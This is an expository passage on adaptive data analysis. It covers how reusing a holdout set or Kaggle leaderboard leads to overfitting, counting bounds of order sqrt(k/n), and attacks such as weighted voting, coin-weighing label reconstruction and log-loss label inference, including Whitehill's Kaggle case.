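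A more realistic workflow produced an even larger error. In *Generalization in Adaptive Data Analysis and Holdout Reuse*, Dwork, Feldman and colleagues (2015) simulated a fairly careful analyst with 10,000 training examples and 10,000 holdout examples. Each example has 10,000 attributes, and the data is again pure noise. The analyst computes each attribute's correlation with the label in both sets, and keeps the attribute only if the two correlations have the same sign and both exceed one standard deviation. The analyst then takes the k remaining attributes with the strongest training correlations and lets them vote, counting each with its sign.

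With k = 500, the reported accuracy averaged more than 63% over 100 runs on both the training set and the holdout, although no classifier could have a true accuracy above 50%. Comparing the two reported accuracies would not have revealed the overfitting.

The simulation's 63% is higher than the 55% the Φ formula gives for 500 queries on 10,000 examples because k = 500 counts only the attributes in the final vote. The analyst looked at the holdout correlations of all 10,000 attributes. About 5% of them, or roughly 504, should qualify by luck, so the 500 chosen are nearly all that qualify. A noise attribute that passes the one-standard-deviation test has an average correlation of 1.53/sqrt(n), almost twice the 0.8/sqrt(n) for attributes chosen only for beating chance. For 500 votes with this higher correlation, the same calculation gives 63.3%, which matches the simulation. Requiring both halves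 to agree does not prevent this overfitting, because the holdout is no longer an independent check once the analyst uses it to choose attributes.

### Freedman's paradox

David Freedman's 1983 simulation is the classic example of this error, and Dwork and colleagues modelled their experiment on it. Freedman fitted one equation to noise variables, then fitted a second using only the variables that had looked significant in the first. The second equation seemed to show real relationships.

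Suppose the analyst screens noise variables at the 25% significance level, then refits the equation using only the survivors. About a quarter of the variables survive, including the one in twenty that would pass at the 5% level by chance. Those make up a fifth of the second equation. If the estimates change little in the refit, about 20% of its variables will look significant at the 5% level, four times the nominal rate.

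The equation as a whole also looks convincing. Statisticians usually judge it by the F-test, which tests whether its variables jointly explain more of the outcome than noise would. Many slightly lucky variables can together explain much of the outcome in the sample, just as a majority vote of many slightly lucky lists can score 57%. Google's account of the paradox attributes the false result to the choice of variables, because the F-test assumes that the analyst picked them without looking at the data.

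This is a worse problem than ordinary multiple testing. Google Research illustrates ordinary multiple testing with a cartoon in which scientists test one colour of jelly bean after another for a link with acne, until one passes at the 5% level. Reporting the luckiest of k colours is like submitting the best of k random lists, and correcting for the number of colours is enough to fix this. Freedman's analyst combines the lucky variables, so a correction would have to cover an equation for every possible subset of variables. With 50 candidate variables, that is 2^50 equations, or about 10^15, although the analyst fits only two.

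## Why k answers cannot buy much more than sqrt(k/n)

An analyst could use k scores differently from the majority-vote attack, for example by choosing each submission based on all the earlier scores, or by using a year of computing time on the final model. No such strategy can raise the bias far above sqrt(k/n), because the k scores have a limited number of possible combinations, and each combination leads to one final model.

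### Counting the transcripts

A deterministic analyst always makes the same next submission after the same scores, so the first submission is fixed before the contest opens. Its score has n + 1 possible values: 0, 1/n, 2/n and so on up to 1. Each value leads to one second submission, whose score again has n + 1 possible values.

After k answers, there are at most (n + 1)^k possible transcripts (full sequences of answers), and so at most (n + 1)^k possible final models. With four hidden labels and one query, at most five of the 16 labellings can be the analyst's final submission. With n = 10,000 and k = 100, there are at most about 10^400 possible final models, compared with about 10^3010 ways to label 10,000 examples.

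Anyone who knew the analyst's method could write out this list before the organiser draws the test set. Every model on it is therefore fixed in advance, and Hoeffding's inequality applies to each one. The analyst's final model depends on the test labels, but it is always on the list, so a bound that holds for every model on the list at once also holds for the final model.

Only scores that are too high matter here, so the factor of 2 in Hoeffding's inequality drops out. For one model on the list,

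P(test accuracy − population accuracy ≥ ε) ≤ exp(−2nε²),

and by the union bound,

P(some model on the list has a bias of at least ε) ≤ (n + 1)^k · exp(−2nε²).

Setting the right-hand side equal to δ and taking logarithms gives 2nε² = k ln(n + 1) + ln(1/δ). With probability at least 1 − δ, the bias of the final model is therefore at most

sqrt((k ln(n + 1) + ln(1/δ)) / (2n)).

The two rates differ only because the lists differ in length. For k models fixed in advance, the list has k entries and the logarithm of its length is ln k, while for k adaptive answers, the list has (n + 1)^k entries and the logarithm is k ln(n + 1).

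Feldman and colleagues prove their upper bound by this kind of count. In *Model Similarity Mitigates Test Set Overuse*, Mania, Miller and colleagues (2019) count (n + 1)^(k−1) possible k-th submissions, because the analyst has seen only k − 1 answers by then. Including all the earlier submissions multiplies the count by only about 1 + 1/n, so a bound that covers them too is barely looser.

### What the proof needs

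An analyst who tosses coins, as in the majority-vote attack, could toss them all before the contest and write down the results. Once those results are fixed, the analyst is deterministic, so the bound holds. It holds for every possible set of results, so it also holds for an analyst who tosses the coins along the way. Feldman and colleagues instead fix the answers first, let the coins vary, and then sum over the possible answers.

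The bound does not depend on the analyst's method or computing power, or on the number of parameters in the model. *Rip van Winkle's Razor* (2021) gives a folklore version of the result, in which a model that takes k bits to describe overfits by at most a constant times sqrt(k/n). For someone who knows the analyst's method, the transcript is a complete description of the final model, however large the model is. This description can be much shorter than a list of all the parameters, whose length is why people usually dismiss such bounds as uninformative for large neural networks.

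The proof requires that the analyst have no information about the test set except the scores. A contest like Kaggle's is a borderline case, because contestants have the test inputs. A contestant who recognises those inputs could build a model that is right on them and deliberately wrong everywhere else, which would produce a large bias without using the scores. Feldman and colleagues rule this out by assuming that the labels are coin tosses unrelated to the inputs. Seeing the inputs then doesn't help, and the same counting argument limits how far the test accuracy can rise above 1/2.

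This argument also requires a finite number of possible answers. In Smith's example of two queries that overfit completely, the first answer is an average with unlimited digits. There are then as many possible transcripts as data sets, so the union bound gives no useful limit on overfitting.

### What "of order sqrt(k/n)" leaves out

For n = 10,000, k = 100 and δ = 0.05, k ln(n + 1) is 921 and ln(1/δ) is 3. The bound is sqrt(924/20,000), or 21.5 percentage points. The majority-vote attack, with low-scoring submissions reversed, gains 3.2 points from the same 100 queries.

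The two figures differ by a factor of 6.7. Leaving aside the small δ term, the bound is sqrt(ln(n + 1)/2) · sqrt(k/n), and the attack's gain is 0.318 · sqrt(k/n). The square root of ln(n + 1) accounts for a factor of 3.0, and the constants (0.707 against 0.318) account for the other 2.2. The bound's multiplier on sqrt(k/n) grows slowly with the size of the test set, from 1.9 for a thousand examples to 2.6 for a million.

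The order sqrt(k/n) therefore describes how the worst bias scales with k and n. Quadrupling the number of queries roughly doubles both the bound and the attack's gain, and quadrupling the number of examples roughly halves them. The abstract of Feldman and colleagues' paper gives the two-class rate as sqrt(k/n), although their theorem also contains the factor ln(n + 1).

The gap between the upper bound and the majority-vote attack matters to an organiser deciding how many queries to allow. Suppose a contest has 10,000 test examples and the organiser wants to be 95% sure that nobody overfits by more than five percentage points. The bound guarantees this for only five queries, while the attack needs about 250 to gain five points. Between five and 250 queries, neither result shows whether the test set is safe.

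Better attacks narrow the range, but no proof can remove the logarithm at large k. With unlimited computing time, an analyst can recover every label exactly with on the order of n/log n queries. If the labels are coin tosses, this gives a bias of 1/2, whereas sqrt(k/n) for the same k shrinks towards zero as n grows.

### Counting bits instead of answers

The proof used the number of queries only to count transcripts. If the organiser's answers can come out in at most 2^t ways, which means that t bits are enough to record them, the same steps give a bias of at most

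sqrt((t ln 2 + ln(1/δ)) / (2n)).

Feldman and colleagues note that this holds for any method of access to the test set that limits the number of bits revealed. They use t where t ln 2 would suffice, so their bound is valid but slightly loose. An exact score on 10,000 examples takes at most 13.3 bits to record, so 100 scores take at most 1,329 bits.

The following limits are for n = 10,000, k = 100 and δ = 0.05.

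| What the final model depends on | Bits | Limit on the bias |
|---|---|---|
| Which of 100 fixed models scored highest | 6.6 | 1.9 points |
| Whether each of 100 scores was above 50% | 100 | 6.0 points |
| 100 scores rounded to whole percentages | 666 | 15.2 points |
| 100 exact scores | 1,329 | 21.5 points |

The majority-vote attack with reversal belongs in the second row, since it uses only whether each score was above or below 50%. It gains 3.2 points, and no method using the same bits could guarantee more than 6.0. When an organiser reveals one bit per query, the worst bias lies between about 0.32 and 0.59 times sqrt(k/n), so there is no logarithmic gap between the bounds.

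With exact scores, most of the gap therefore comes from information that the attack doesn't use. The exact score of a random submission carries about 7.7 bits on average, and the attack uses one of them. The average is below the full 13.3 bits because most scores are close to 50%.

Dwork and colleagues put the argument in its general form in 2015. Suppose a later analysis would go wrong with probability at most β if the earlier results were fixed in advance. If those results can come out in at most 2^t ways, the later analysis goes wrong with probability at most 2^t · β, even though all the analyses use the same data. The error can be overfitting, a false discovery or anything else. For example, a scientist who has learned ten bits from a data set can still run a valid test at the 5% level by requiring significance at 0.05/1,024, or about 0.005%. The bits from successive analyses add up,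 so the rule works for any number of stages.

Dwork and colleagues also warn that the limit has to be on the possible outcomes, not on the average amount of information (Shannon's mutual information). Suppose an organiser publishes all 10,000 labels with probability 1% and otherwise publishes nothing. On average this releases 100 bits, the same as 100 yes-or-no answers. But it gives an analyst a 1% chance of a perfect score, whereas 100 yes-or-no answers about coin-toss labels give a chance of at most 2^−9,900. A limit on average information keeps the average bias small, but it protects much less against rare, very large biases.

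### Splitting the test set instead

Splitting the test set into k parts and using each part once restores independence but leaves only n/k examples per answer. With n/k in place of n, Hoeffding's inequality and a union bound over the k answers give a margin of

sqrt(k ln(k/δ) / (2n)).

This is Smith's rate of sqrt(k log k / n) with explicit constants. For 100 queries on 10,000 examples, each part has 100 examples and the margin is 19.5 points. Reusing all 10,000 examples for every query has a slightly worse guarantee of 21.5 points.

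So the proof's worst-case guarantee for reusing the whole test set is no better than the guarantee for using each example once. Feldman and Steinke (2017), in *Calibrating Noise to Variance in Adaptive Data Analysis*, make the same point about statistical queries in general.

The guarantees are similar, but splitting produces larger errors because it makes every answer noisy, no matter who asks. If 100 contestants submit random guesses and each is scored on a separate set of 100 examples, each score has a standard deviation of five points, and the best will be about 12.5 points too high. If they are all scored on the full 10,000 examples, the best will be only about 1.25 points too high. Even the majority-vote attack on the full set would gain a contestant only 3.2 points, about a quarter of the error that splitting produces without an attack.

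Splitting also makes similar models harder to compare, because their sampling errors no longer partly cancel when they are scored on different examples. Smith points out that the organiser must know k in advance and that everyone using the data must agree on the partition, which is difficult when several research groups share one data set.

With both plain scores and splitting, the organiser answers without using randomness. Cohen, Kaplan and colleagues (2026) proved in *Is Randomness Necessary for Adaptive Data Analysis?* that the lack of randomness alone keeps the number of safe queries roughly proportional to n. Against any deterministic method, some analyst can force an error of more than ten points within order n log n yes-or-no queries. Organisers who add suitable random noise can answer about n² queries.

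Their proof reverses the counting argument. The analyst knows the organiser's procedure, so can work out what it would answer for every data set the organiser might hold. The analyst then looks for a query to which any accurate answer rules out a fixed fraction of the data sets still possible. After on the order of n log n such queries, only one data set is left, and the analyst can overfit to it at will. This attack requires unlimited computing power. Cohen and colleagues show that, under a standard assumption from cryptography, a deterministic procedure can also answer about n² queries accurately if the analyst has realistic computing power.

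### Why honest reuse can do much better

The bound of 21.5 points covers the worst case, in which the analyst ends up with the most overfitted of 10^400 possible final models. Someone trying to build a good model has no reason to end up with that one, and their choices usually depend on far less than the full transcript.

Suppose a developer submits 100 versions of a model, asks only whether each one beats the best so far, and builds on those that do and discards the rest. The transcript is then a string of 100 yes-or-no answers. If at most five are "yes", there are about 79 million possible transcripts, compared with 10^400 for exact scores. The limit on the bias falls to 3.3 points, which is not much more than the 1.9 points for 100 models fixed in advance. Blum and Hardt based their reporting rule, the Ladder, on this kind of count.

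Memory matters as well. Zrnic and Hardt (2019), in *Natural Analysts in Adaptive Data Analysis*, study analysts for whom the influence of an old answer shrinks by a factor λ with each new one. After enough rounds an old answer no longer changes anything, so each query depends in effect only on the last few answers. An organiser can then keep the error to order sqrt(K log k / n), where K is about

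ln(1/(1 − λ)) / ln(1/λ).

K is 1 for λ = 0.5, about 22 for λ = 0.9 and about 460 for λ = 0.99. For any fixed λ, the bound depends only on the logarithm of the number of queries, as it does for models fixed in advance. As λ approaches 1, the analyst forgets less, and the bound returns to order sqrt(k/n), up to logarithms. Zrnic and Hardt also get a bound that grows only logarithmically in k for the opposite case, in which early answers shape the analyst's choices and later ones matter less and less.

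It is doubtful that many developers forget in the required sense. A developer who keeps every change that raised the score may not remember any old scores, but the current model still contains all those decisions. Rogers and colleagues raise the related difficulty that the guarantee applies only to analysts whose habits someone can verify. An organiser who sees only submissions cannot verify those habits.

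Mania and colleagues shorten the list in another way, by counting clusters of similar models instead of individual models. This works because the test accuracies of similar models deviate from their true accuracies by similar amounts. If there are few enough clusters, the bound for k adaptive queries is only as large as the ordinary bound for sqrt(k) queries, so 100 queries would count as ten.

This requires very similar models. With n = 10,000 and k = 100, the formula requires every model on the list to match some representative of its cluster on about 99.2% of examples, meaning that both are right or both are wrong. The condition also covers models that the analyst would have built if the scores had been different, so nobody can check it by comparing only the models that exist.

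## Attacks that extract more from each answer

On a test set of 10,000 examples, the exact score of a random submission carries nearly eight bits of information, and the majority-vote attack uses only one of them. An analyst can use more by weighting the votes, which requires only the scores. They can also work out some of the labels exactly, but this requires precise scores and control over the guess at each example. If the organiser reports log loss, a metric for models that output probabilities, a single score can reveal several labels.

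### Weighting each vote by its score

In place of equal votes, Feldman and colleagues use Bayes' rule to work out how much each list's vote should count.

Take one test example, and let α_j be the test accuracy of the j-th random list. If the hidden label is 1, list j has a 1 at that example with probability α_j and a 0 with probability 1 − α_j. If the hidden label is 0, the two probabilities swap. Guesses from different lists are independent given the scores, so

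P(all k guesses | label 1) = (product of α_j over lists that guessed 1) × (product of 1 − α_j over lists that guessed 0),

and the same formula with α_j and 1 − α_j exchanged gives the probability if the label is 0. The scores alone don't favour either label, because a random list has the same chance of any given score whatever the true labels are. If the analyst has no other information, the odds of 1 against 0 are therefore the ratio of the two products. Taking the logarithm turns this ratio into a vote in which list j has the weight

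w_j = ln(α_j / (1 − α_j)).

The analyst adds the weights of the lists with a guess of 1, subtracts the weights of those with a guess of 0, and predicts 1 if the result is positive. A list that scored 52% has a weight of 0.08 and one that scored 50.5% has a weight of 0.02, so one list at 52% counts as much as four at 50.5%. A list that scored exactly 50% has no weight, and one that scored below 50% has a negative weight, which reverses its guesses.

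Feldman and colleagues call this attack NB, for naive Bayes, a standard classification method that multiplies probabilities as if the pieces of evidence were independent. The analyst's coin tosses make that assumption true here, though it is false in most applications. AdaBoost, the best-known boosting algorithm, combines its weak predictors using the same weights as NB.

### What the weights gain

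Write x_j for α_j − 1/2, the edge of list j. For scores near 1/2, w_j is very nearly 4x_j, and since multiplying all the weights by the same number doesn't change the outcome, the analyst can use x_j itself. A vote from list j then adds x_j to the correct side with probability 1/2 + x_j and subtracts it otherwise. Its mean is 2x_j² and its variance is about x_j². For all k lists together,

mean / standard deviation = 2 · sqrt(x_1² + ... + x_k²).

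The average of x_j² is the variance of a random score, 1/(4n), so the sum is close to k/(4n) and the ratio is close to sqrt(k/n). Hence

P(weighted vote right at a given label) ≈ Φ(sqrt(k/n)) ≈ 1/2 + 0.4 · sqrt(k/n).

The unweighted vote with low scorers reversed has an accuracy of Φ(sqrt(2k/(πn))), so it needs π/2 times as many queries as the weighted vote, or 57% more, to reach the same accuracy. On 4,000 examples, the weighted vote reaches 60% with about 260 queries instead of 400. On 10,000 examples, it gains five points with about 160 queries instead of 250. This narrows the range of query counts covered by neither a guarantee nor a known attack.

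Feldman and colleagues also simulated both attacks on synthetic test sets with random binary labels. Their version of Blum and Hardt's attack reversed the low scorers, so the two attacks differed only in their weighting. The weighted attack produced a larger bias on average over ten runs. By the formulas, the difference in percentage points should be largest when k is close to n. At k = n, the weighted attack should reach 84% accuracy, compared with 79% for the unweighted one.

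### In what sense the weighted vote is optimal

Feldman and colleagues prove that the weighted vote has the highest expected accuracy of any point-wise attack with uniformly random queries. A point-wise attack predicts each label using only the guesses at that example and the k scores. The weighted vote is optimal because it picks the more probable value of each label given that information. Feldman and colleagues also prove that the gain is of order sqrt(k/n), by analysing a cruder vote among lists that scored clearly above chance. The weighted vote must do at least as well, though this argument doesn't give the constant 0.4.

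An analyst might still do better by submitting lists that aren't random. Acharya and Suresh (2019), in *Optimal multiclass overfitting by sequence reconstruction from Hamming queries*, divide the examples into groups and give every example in a group the same guess. With two classes and k groups, the analyst can find out how many 1s each group contains and then predict the more common label for the whole group. If the labels are coin tosses, the majority in a group of n/k examples exceeds half the group by an average of 0.4/sqrt(n/k), as a share of the group. This equals 0.4 · sqrt(k/n), so for small k/n the method gains as much as the weighted vote.

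The other possibility is to drop the point-wise restriction and reason about several labels together. This can help because the guesses in a list are not independent given its score.

### Hidden labels as counterfeit coins

Erdős and Rényi (1963) posed the problem of identifying a hidden sequence of n zeros and ones by submitting test sequences and learning how many places in each match the hidden one. This number is the test accuracy multiplied by n. They connected the problem to a puzzle in which the task is to find all the counterfeits among n coins in as few weighings as possible. Counterfeit coins have a known weight that differs from that of a genuine coin, so weighing any set of coins on a spring scale shows how many are counterfeit.

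Three weighings are enough for four coins. Let y1 to y4 be 1 for a counterfeit coin and 0 for a genuine one, and weigh the sets {1,2,4}, {1,3,4} and {2,3,4}. The three counts are

a = y1 + y2 + y4, b = y1 + y3 + y4, c = y2 + y3 + y4.

Their sum is 2(y1 + y2 + y3) + 3·y4, which is odd exactly when y4 = 1. Once y4 is known, the sum gives y1 + y2 + y3. Subtracting y1 + y2, which equals a − y4, leaves y3, and the other two coins follow the same way.

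To weigh labels with accuracy queries, the analyst first submits a baseline list of all 0s. Let R_0 be the number of right guesses in it. The analyst then changes the guesses in a set S from 0 to 1 and gets R_S right. Each hidden 1 in S adds a right guess and each hidden 0 removes one. If S contains w hidden 1s, the number right changes by w − (|S| − w), so

w = (R_S − R_0 + |S|) / 2.

For example, suppose the hidden labels are 1, 0, 1, 1. The baseline gets one label right, and the lists 1101, 1011 and 0111 get two, four and two right. The formula turns these scores into counts of 2, 3 and 2. Their sum, 7, is odd, so the fourth label is 1, and the rest of the calculation gives 1, 0, 1 for the first three.

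Counting the baseline, this takes four queries for four labels, no fewer than testing them one at a time. Five is the smallest number of labels that can be recovered with fewer queries than labels. *On the Metric Dimension of Cartesian Products of Graphs* gives four lists that are enough: 00000, 00011, 00101 and 01001. The first gives the total number of 1s, and the others then give y4 + y5, y3 + y5 and y2 + y5. Adding these three sums and subtracting the total leaves 2·y5 − y1, which is −1, 0, 1 or 2, depending on the values of y1 and y5, with a different result for each pair.

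### How many queries reveal every label

The saving grows with the size of the test set. Each answer has at most n + 1 possible values and the answers must distinguish 2^n labellings, so k must be at least n/log2(n + 1), or 753 for n = 10,000. Erdős and Rényi showed that order n/log n queries are also enough. *Finding Weighted Graphs by Combinatorial Search* (2012) gives their upper bound as about 3.17 · n/log2(n) weighings.

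Their argument uses random weighings and shows that, with high probability, no two labellings give the same answers. Finding the labelling that fits the answers could still require checking all 2^n possibilities. Bernt Lindström and, independently, David Cantor and W. H. Mills found explicit schemes in the 1960s. According to *The exact asymptotic constant in the metric dimension of Jaccard space* (2026), Lindström's scheme identifies r · 2^(r−1) coins in 2^r − 1 weighings, which is four coins in three weighings for r = 2 and 11,264 coins in 2,047 weighings for r = 11. A version for sizes in between handles 10,000 coins in 1,879 weighings. Including the baseline query, 1,880 accuracy queries therefore reveal all 10,000 labels, and the analyst can write down every query in advance.

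If the labels are random, like fair coin tosses, each answer carries only 7.7 bits on average, so no scheme that fixes its queries in advance could do this with fewer than about 1,300 queries.

Feldman and colleagues credit the first efficient algorithm for two classes to Bshouty, in *Optimal Algorithms for the Coin Weighing Problem with a Spring Scale*, but Bshouty notes that the schemes from the 1960s already run in polynomial time. Bshouty adds a simpler construction, which recovers the coins with a Fourier transform, and an efficient algorithm that needs fewer weighings when only a small share of the coins are counterfeit. Under either account, binary labels can be recovered efficiently.

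### When reconstruction beats voting

An analyst with too few queries to reconstruct every test label can reconstruct t of them exactly and guess the rest. The analyst keeps the guesses on the other examples fixed between queries, so their contribution cancels when the analyst subtracts the baseline accuracy. Guessing would have gotten half of the t labels right on average, so the expected gain over 50% accuracy is t/(2n).

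With Lindström's scheme, k queries recover about k · log2(k)/2 labels, for a gain of k · log2(k)/(4n). This exceeds the weighted vote's 0.4 · sqrt(k/n) when

k · (ln k)² > 1.2n.

For 10,000 examples, the two are equal at about 370 queries, where each gains between seven and eight points. For 50,000 examples, the crossover is at about 1,200 queries.

The table gives expected test accuracy for n = 10,000. The second column shows results for an attack that Feldman and colleagues call the linear scan, in which the analyst changes one guess per query and checks whether the score goes up.

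| Queries k | Linear scan | Unweighted vote, low scorers reversed | Weighted vote | Partial reconstruction |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| 100 | 50.5% | 53.2% | 54.0% | 51.6% |
| 400 | 52.0% | 56.3% | 57.9% | 58.3% |
| 1,000 | 55.0% | 60.0% | 62.4% | 74.7% |
| 1,880 | 59.4% | 63.5% | 66.8% | 100% |

Voting gives a small advantage on every example, and its gain grows only with the square root of k, whereas reconstruction targets only a few labels at first but has a gain that grows slightly faster than k. An organiser who allows a few hundred queries on a test set of this size should worry about voting, and one who allows two thousand should assume that a determined analyst can learn every label.

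### What reconstruction requires

Reconstructing labels exactly requires exact counts. With four coins, the fourth label depends on whether the sum of the counts is odd or even, so an error of one in any count reverses it. Kaggle reports scores to five decimals, which is precise enough to recover exact counts on fewer than 100,000 examples. Rounding to whole percentages on 10,000 examples can move each count by up to 50, which prevents exact reconstruction but hardly affects a voting attack.

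*Algorithms for the Coin Weighing Problems with the Presence of Noise*, by Bshouty and Mazzawi, shows how to recover all the labels with order n/log n weighings even if up to n^c answers are wrong or missing, for any constant c below 1. The other answers must be exact, however, and rounding to whole percentages changes nearly all of them.

The attack is also harder if the analyst doesn't know which examples the organiser scores. Suppose a contest has 12,000 unlabelled examples and the public leaderboard uses an unknown 4,000 of them. Changing a guess from 0 to 1 may raise the number of correct guesses by one, lower it by one or leave it unchanged. This is a puzzle with three kinds of coin, and Bshouty also constructs weighings for coins with more than two possible weights. Reconstruction is still possible in principle, but the analyst has to work out which of the three cases applies to each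 of the 12,000 examples to learn 4,000 labels.

An analyst who must submit a model and never sees the test inputs can't change the guess on one chosen example, so these schemes don't apply. The weighted vote works with or without this restriction.

### Why log loss can reveal more

Many contests ask for probabilities instead of labels and score them by log loss. For each example, the organiser takes the negative natural logarithm of the probability that the submission gave to the correct label. The log loss is the average of these values over all n examples. A perfect submission scores 0, and one that gives every label a probability of 1/2 scores 0.69.

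An accuracy score only counts correct guesses, so many labellings share the same score. With log loss, the analyst's choice of probabilities determines how much each label changes the total. If a label of 1 instead of 0 changes the total by one unit at the first example, two at the second, four at the third and so on, every labelling has a different total. The analyst can then read the labels from the total as if they were the digits of a binary number.

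Aggarwal, Kasiviswanathan and colleagues (2021), in *Label Inference Attacks from Log-loss Scores*, do the same with prime numbers. In their example, the analyst gives five labels odds of 2, 3, 5, 7 and 11 of being 1, or probabilities of 2/3, 3/4, 5/6, 7/8 and 11/12. If the true labels are 0, 1, 1, 0, 1, the probabilities given to the correct labels are 1/3, 3/4, 5/6, 1/8 and 11/12. Their product is 165/6,912, and the log loss is 0.747. The denominator is 3 × 4 × 6 × 8 × 12 whatever the labels are, so the analyst can recover 165 from the score. Since 165 = 3 × 5 × 11, the second, third and fifth labels must be 1.

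With unlimited digits, one such score reveals the labels of a test set of any size. The counting argument behind the sqrt(k/n) limit still holds, but it no longer gives any protection, because a log-loss score can have 2^n possible values instead of the n + 1 of an accuracy score. One answer of n bits raises the limit on the bias to 59 points, more than the 50 points that an analyst could gain.

Real scores have a limited number of digits, and a score of b bits can reveal at most b binary labels. Recovering 10,000 labels from 64-bit scores therefore takes at least 157 queries, which is still far fewer than the 1,300 or more that accuracy scores require. Aggarwal and colleagues give a formula for an attacker with limited precision that, leaving out constants, yields about 11 queries for 10,000 labels with 64-bit numbers. This cannot be right if the scores themselves have only 64 bits, because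 11 scores would contain only 704 bits.

### Whitehill's attack on a Kaggle contest

Whitehill (2017), in *Climbing the Kaggle Leaderboard by Exploiting the Log-Loss Oracle*, carried out an attack of this kind in a Kaggle contest on cervical cancer screening. The first stage had 512 test images in three classes. Kaggle allowed five submissions a day and reported each submission's log loss on all 512 images to five decimal places.

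Whitehill recovered the labels in small batches. Each submission gave the labels from earlier batches a probability of nearly 1, so they added almost nothing to the loss. It gave images in later batches a probability of 1/3 for every class, which adds ln 3 per image whatever the label is. Subtracting these known amounts left the loss on the current batch, which Whitehill compared with the loss for every possible labelling of the batch. A batch of six images has 3^6 = 729 labellings, which a computer can check immediately.

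The batch size depends on the precision of the reported loss. Rounding to five decimals can shift the loss by 0.000005, so the analyst can be sure of telling two labellings apart only if their losses differ by at least twice that, or 0.00001. Whitehill tried about 10,000 random sets of probabilities and found one for six images in which the closest two labellings differed by 0.00152 in average loss over the batch. Averaged over all 512 images, the difference is 0.000018, which is just enough. For seven images, Whitehill never found a set with a batch difference above 0.0001, which would change the reported loss by only 0.0000014.

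A better search could not have raised the batch size much. Contest organisers often restrict probabilities to between 10^−15 and 1 − 10^−15, so the loss on one image is at most 34.5. A batch of m images in three classes has 3^m possible losses, which must all fit into that range. Whitehill proves that the smallest difference between any two of them is therefore at most 34.5/(3^m − 1). With 512 images and losses reported to five decimals, this allows batches of at most ten.

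The attack recovered all 512 labels in fewer than 100 submissions. An analyst who saw only accuracy scores and fixed every submission in advance would have needed at least 149, since each such score carries about 5.5 bits. Whitehill reached a log loss of 0.00000 and placed fourth out of 848 on the first-stage leaderboard without training a model. The final ranking used a larger test set, and these images made up about a quarter of it. Whitehill had submitted 1/3 for every class on the remaining images and fell to 225th place.

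Larger test sets offer some protection when scores are reported to the same number of decimals, because each label changes the average less. Whitehill's probabilities for batches of four separate the closest labellings by 0.019 within the batch. With 10,000 test examples, that gap would shrink to less than 0.00001 in the reported score, too little to identify every label with certainty.

Adding noise to the scores is not a complete defence if the organiser accepts extreme probabilities. *Reconstructing Test Labels from Noisy Loss Functions* (Aggarwal, Kasiviswanathan and colleagues, 2021) proves that an analyst can recover every label from one score with an error below τ if and only if every two labellings give losses at least 2τ apart. Log loss has no upper limit, so the analyst can spread the losses as far apart as necessary by moving the probabilities closer to 0 and 1. The required odds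 soon become too extreme for a computer's ordinary number format, and limits on how close probabilities can get to 0 or 1, such as 10^−15, rule them out. The paper also shows that a single exact score under squared error can identify every label.

Whitehill also simulated a contest in which the organiser scores an unknown 512 of 2,048 examples. To find one scored example, the analyst gives an example probabilities other than 1/3 and checks whether the loss moves away from ln 3. The analyst estimates the number of scored examples from the size of the change, then tests four examples at a time, searching over their labels and which of them are scored.

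This takes about 512 submissions, roughly one per recovered label, and accuracy depends heavily on rounding. The inferred labels were 93.6% correct with five decimals, 59.4% with three, and 38.8% with one, which is not far above the 33.3% expected from guessing.

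## More classes and better starting models

The attacks described so far assume that each hidden label is one of two equally likely values and that the analyst starts with only random guesses. Few benchmarks fit these assumptions. ImageNet, a collection of photographs for comparing image classifiers, has 1,000 classes, and its users start with models that already label most of the images correctly. More classes make a test set harder to overfit. A good starting model leaves fewer errors to correct, but the analyst can also use it to pick out the examples and labels worth guessing.

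### Why more classes help

Suppose there are m equally likely classes and the analyst guesses at random. Each guess is right with probability 1/m. The variance of one guess is (1/m)(1 − 1/m), or nearly 1/m when m is large, so the score has a standard deviation of about

1/sqrt(mn).

On 10,000 examples with two classes, a list of random guesses gets 5,000 labels right, give or take 50. With ten classes it gets 1,000 right, give or take 30, and with 100 classes it gets 100 right, give or take 10. An attack finds lucky guesses and combines them, and with 100 classes the number of correct guesses varies by only a fifth as much as with two.

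Feldman and colleagues show that the number of queries needed for a given bias grows at least in proportion to the number of classes m, up to logarithms, as long as k is below about n/m. They point out that the extra information in each label cannot explain this growth, which comes from the small variance of a rare event. Naming one of 1,000 classes takes ten bits, compared with one bit for a binary label, which would suggest that an analyst needs only about ten times as many queries.

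### The upper bound for m classes

The proof counts transcripts, as it does for two classes. The difference is in the inequality for a single labelling. Hoeffding's inequality uses only the fact that each guess counts as 0 or 1, so it gives the same margin whether a guess is right half the time or once in a thousand. Feldman and colleagues replace it with a Chernoff bound, which takes the probability of a right guess into account. If the labels are uniformly random, then for one fixed labelling

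P(test accuracy ≥ 1/m + ε) ≤ exp(−mnε² / (2 + mε)).

Multiplying the right-hand side by (n + 1)^k, the number of possible transcripts, and requiring the result to be at most δ gives the condition

mnε² / (2 + mε) ≥ b, where b = k ln(n + 1) + ln(1/δ).

If mε is at most 2, the denominator is at most 4, and ε = 2 · sqrt(b/(mn)) satisfies the condition. If mε is larger than 2, the denominator is at most 2mε, and ε = 2b/n satisfies it. With probability at least 1 − δ, the final accuracy therefore exceeds 1/m by at most

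2 · max(sqrt(b/(mn)), b/n),

which is of order max(sqrt(k log n / (mn)), k log n / n).

For ten queries on 10,000 examples and δ = 0.05, the limit is 13.8 percentage points with two classes, 6.2 with ten and 2.0 with 100. With 1,000 classes it is still 1.9, because the second term has taken over and does not depend on m. That term applies once the limit on the gain exceeds 2/m, or twice the accuracy of guessing. From there on, the bound allows each query to add about 18 right answers on a test set of this size, however many classes there are. (The constants are loose. For two classes the formula gives exactly twice the limit from Hoeffding's inequality.)

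The bound assumes that the analyst has no idea which labels are likely, and nobody enters a real contest in that position.

### Voting among many classes

The weighted vote from the binary case carries over with one change. If list j has test accuracy α_j, it guesses the true class with probability α_j and each particular wrong class with probability (1 − α_j)/(m − 1). By Bayes' rule, the list should add

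w_j = ln(α_j (m − 1) / (1 − α_j))

to the total of whichever class it guessed, and the analyst predicts the class with the highest total. Feldman and colleagues prove that this vote gains at least order sqrt(k/(m²n)) over guessing, provided that k is at most n and at least of order ln n + m ln m.

The extra factor of m comes from the number of rival classes. Under a normal approximation, the true class leads any particular rival by about sqrt(k/n) standard deviations, almost regardless of m. With two classes it has only one rival to beat, but with 100 it has 99, and usually at least one of them gets more votes by chance. The same approximation gives a gain of 0.40 · sqrt(k/n) for two classes, 0.16 · sqrt(k/n) for ten and 0.025 · sqrt(k/n) for 100, provided there are enough queries for every class to collect a good number of votes. These constants shrink slightly more slowly than 1/m because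 the luckiest rival is further ahead when m is large, which makes a small lead matter a little more.

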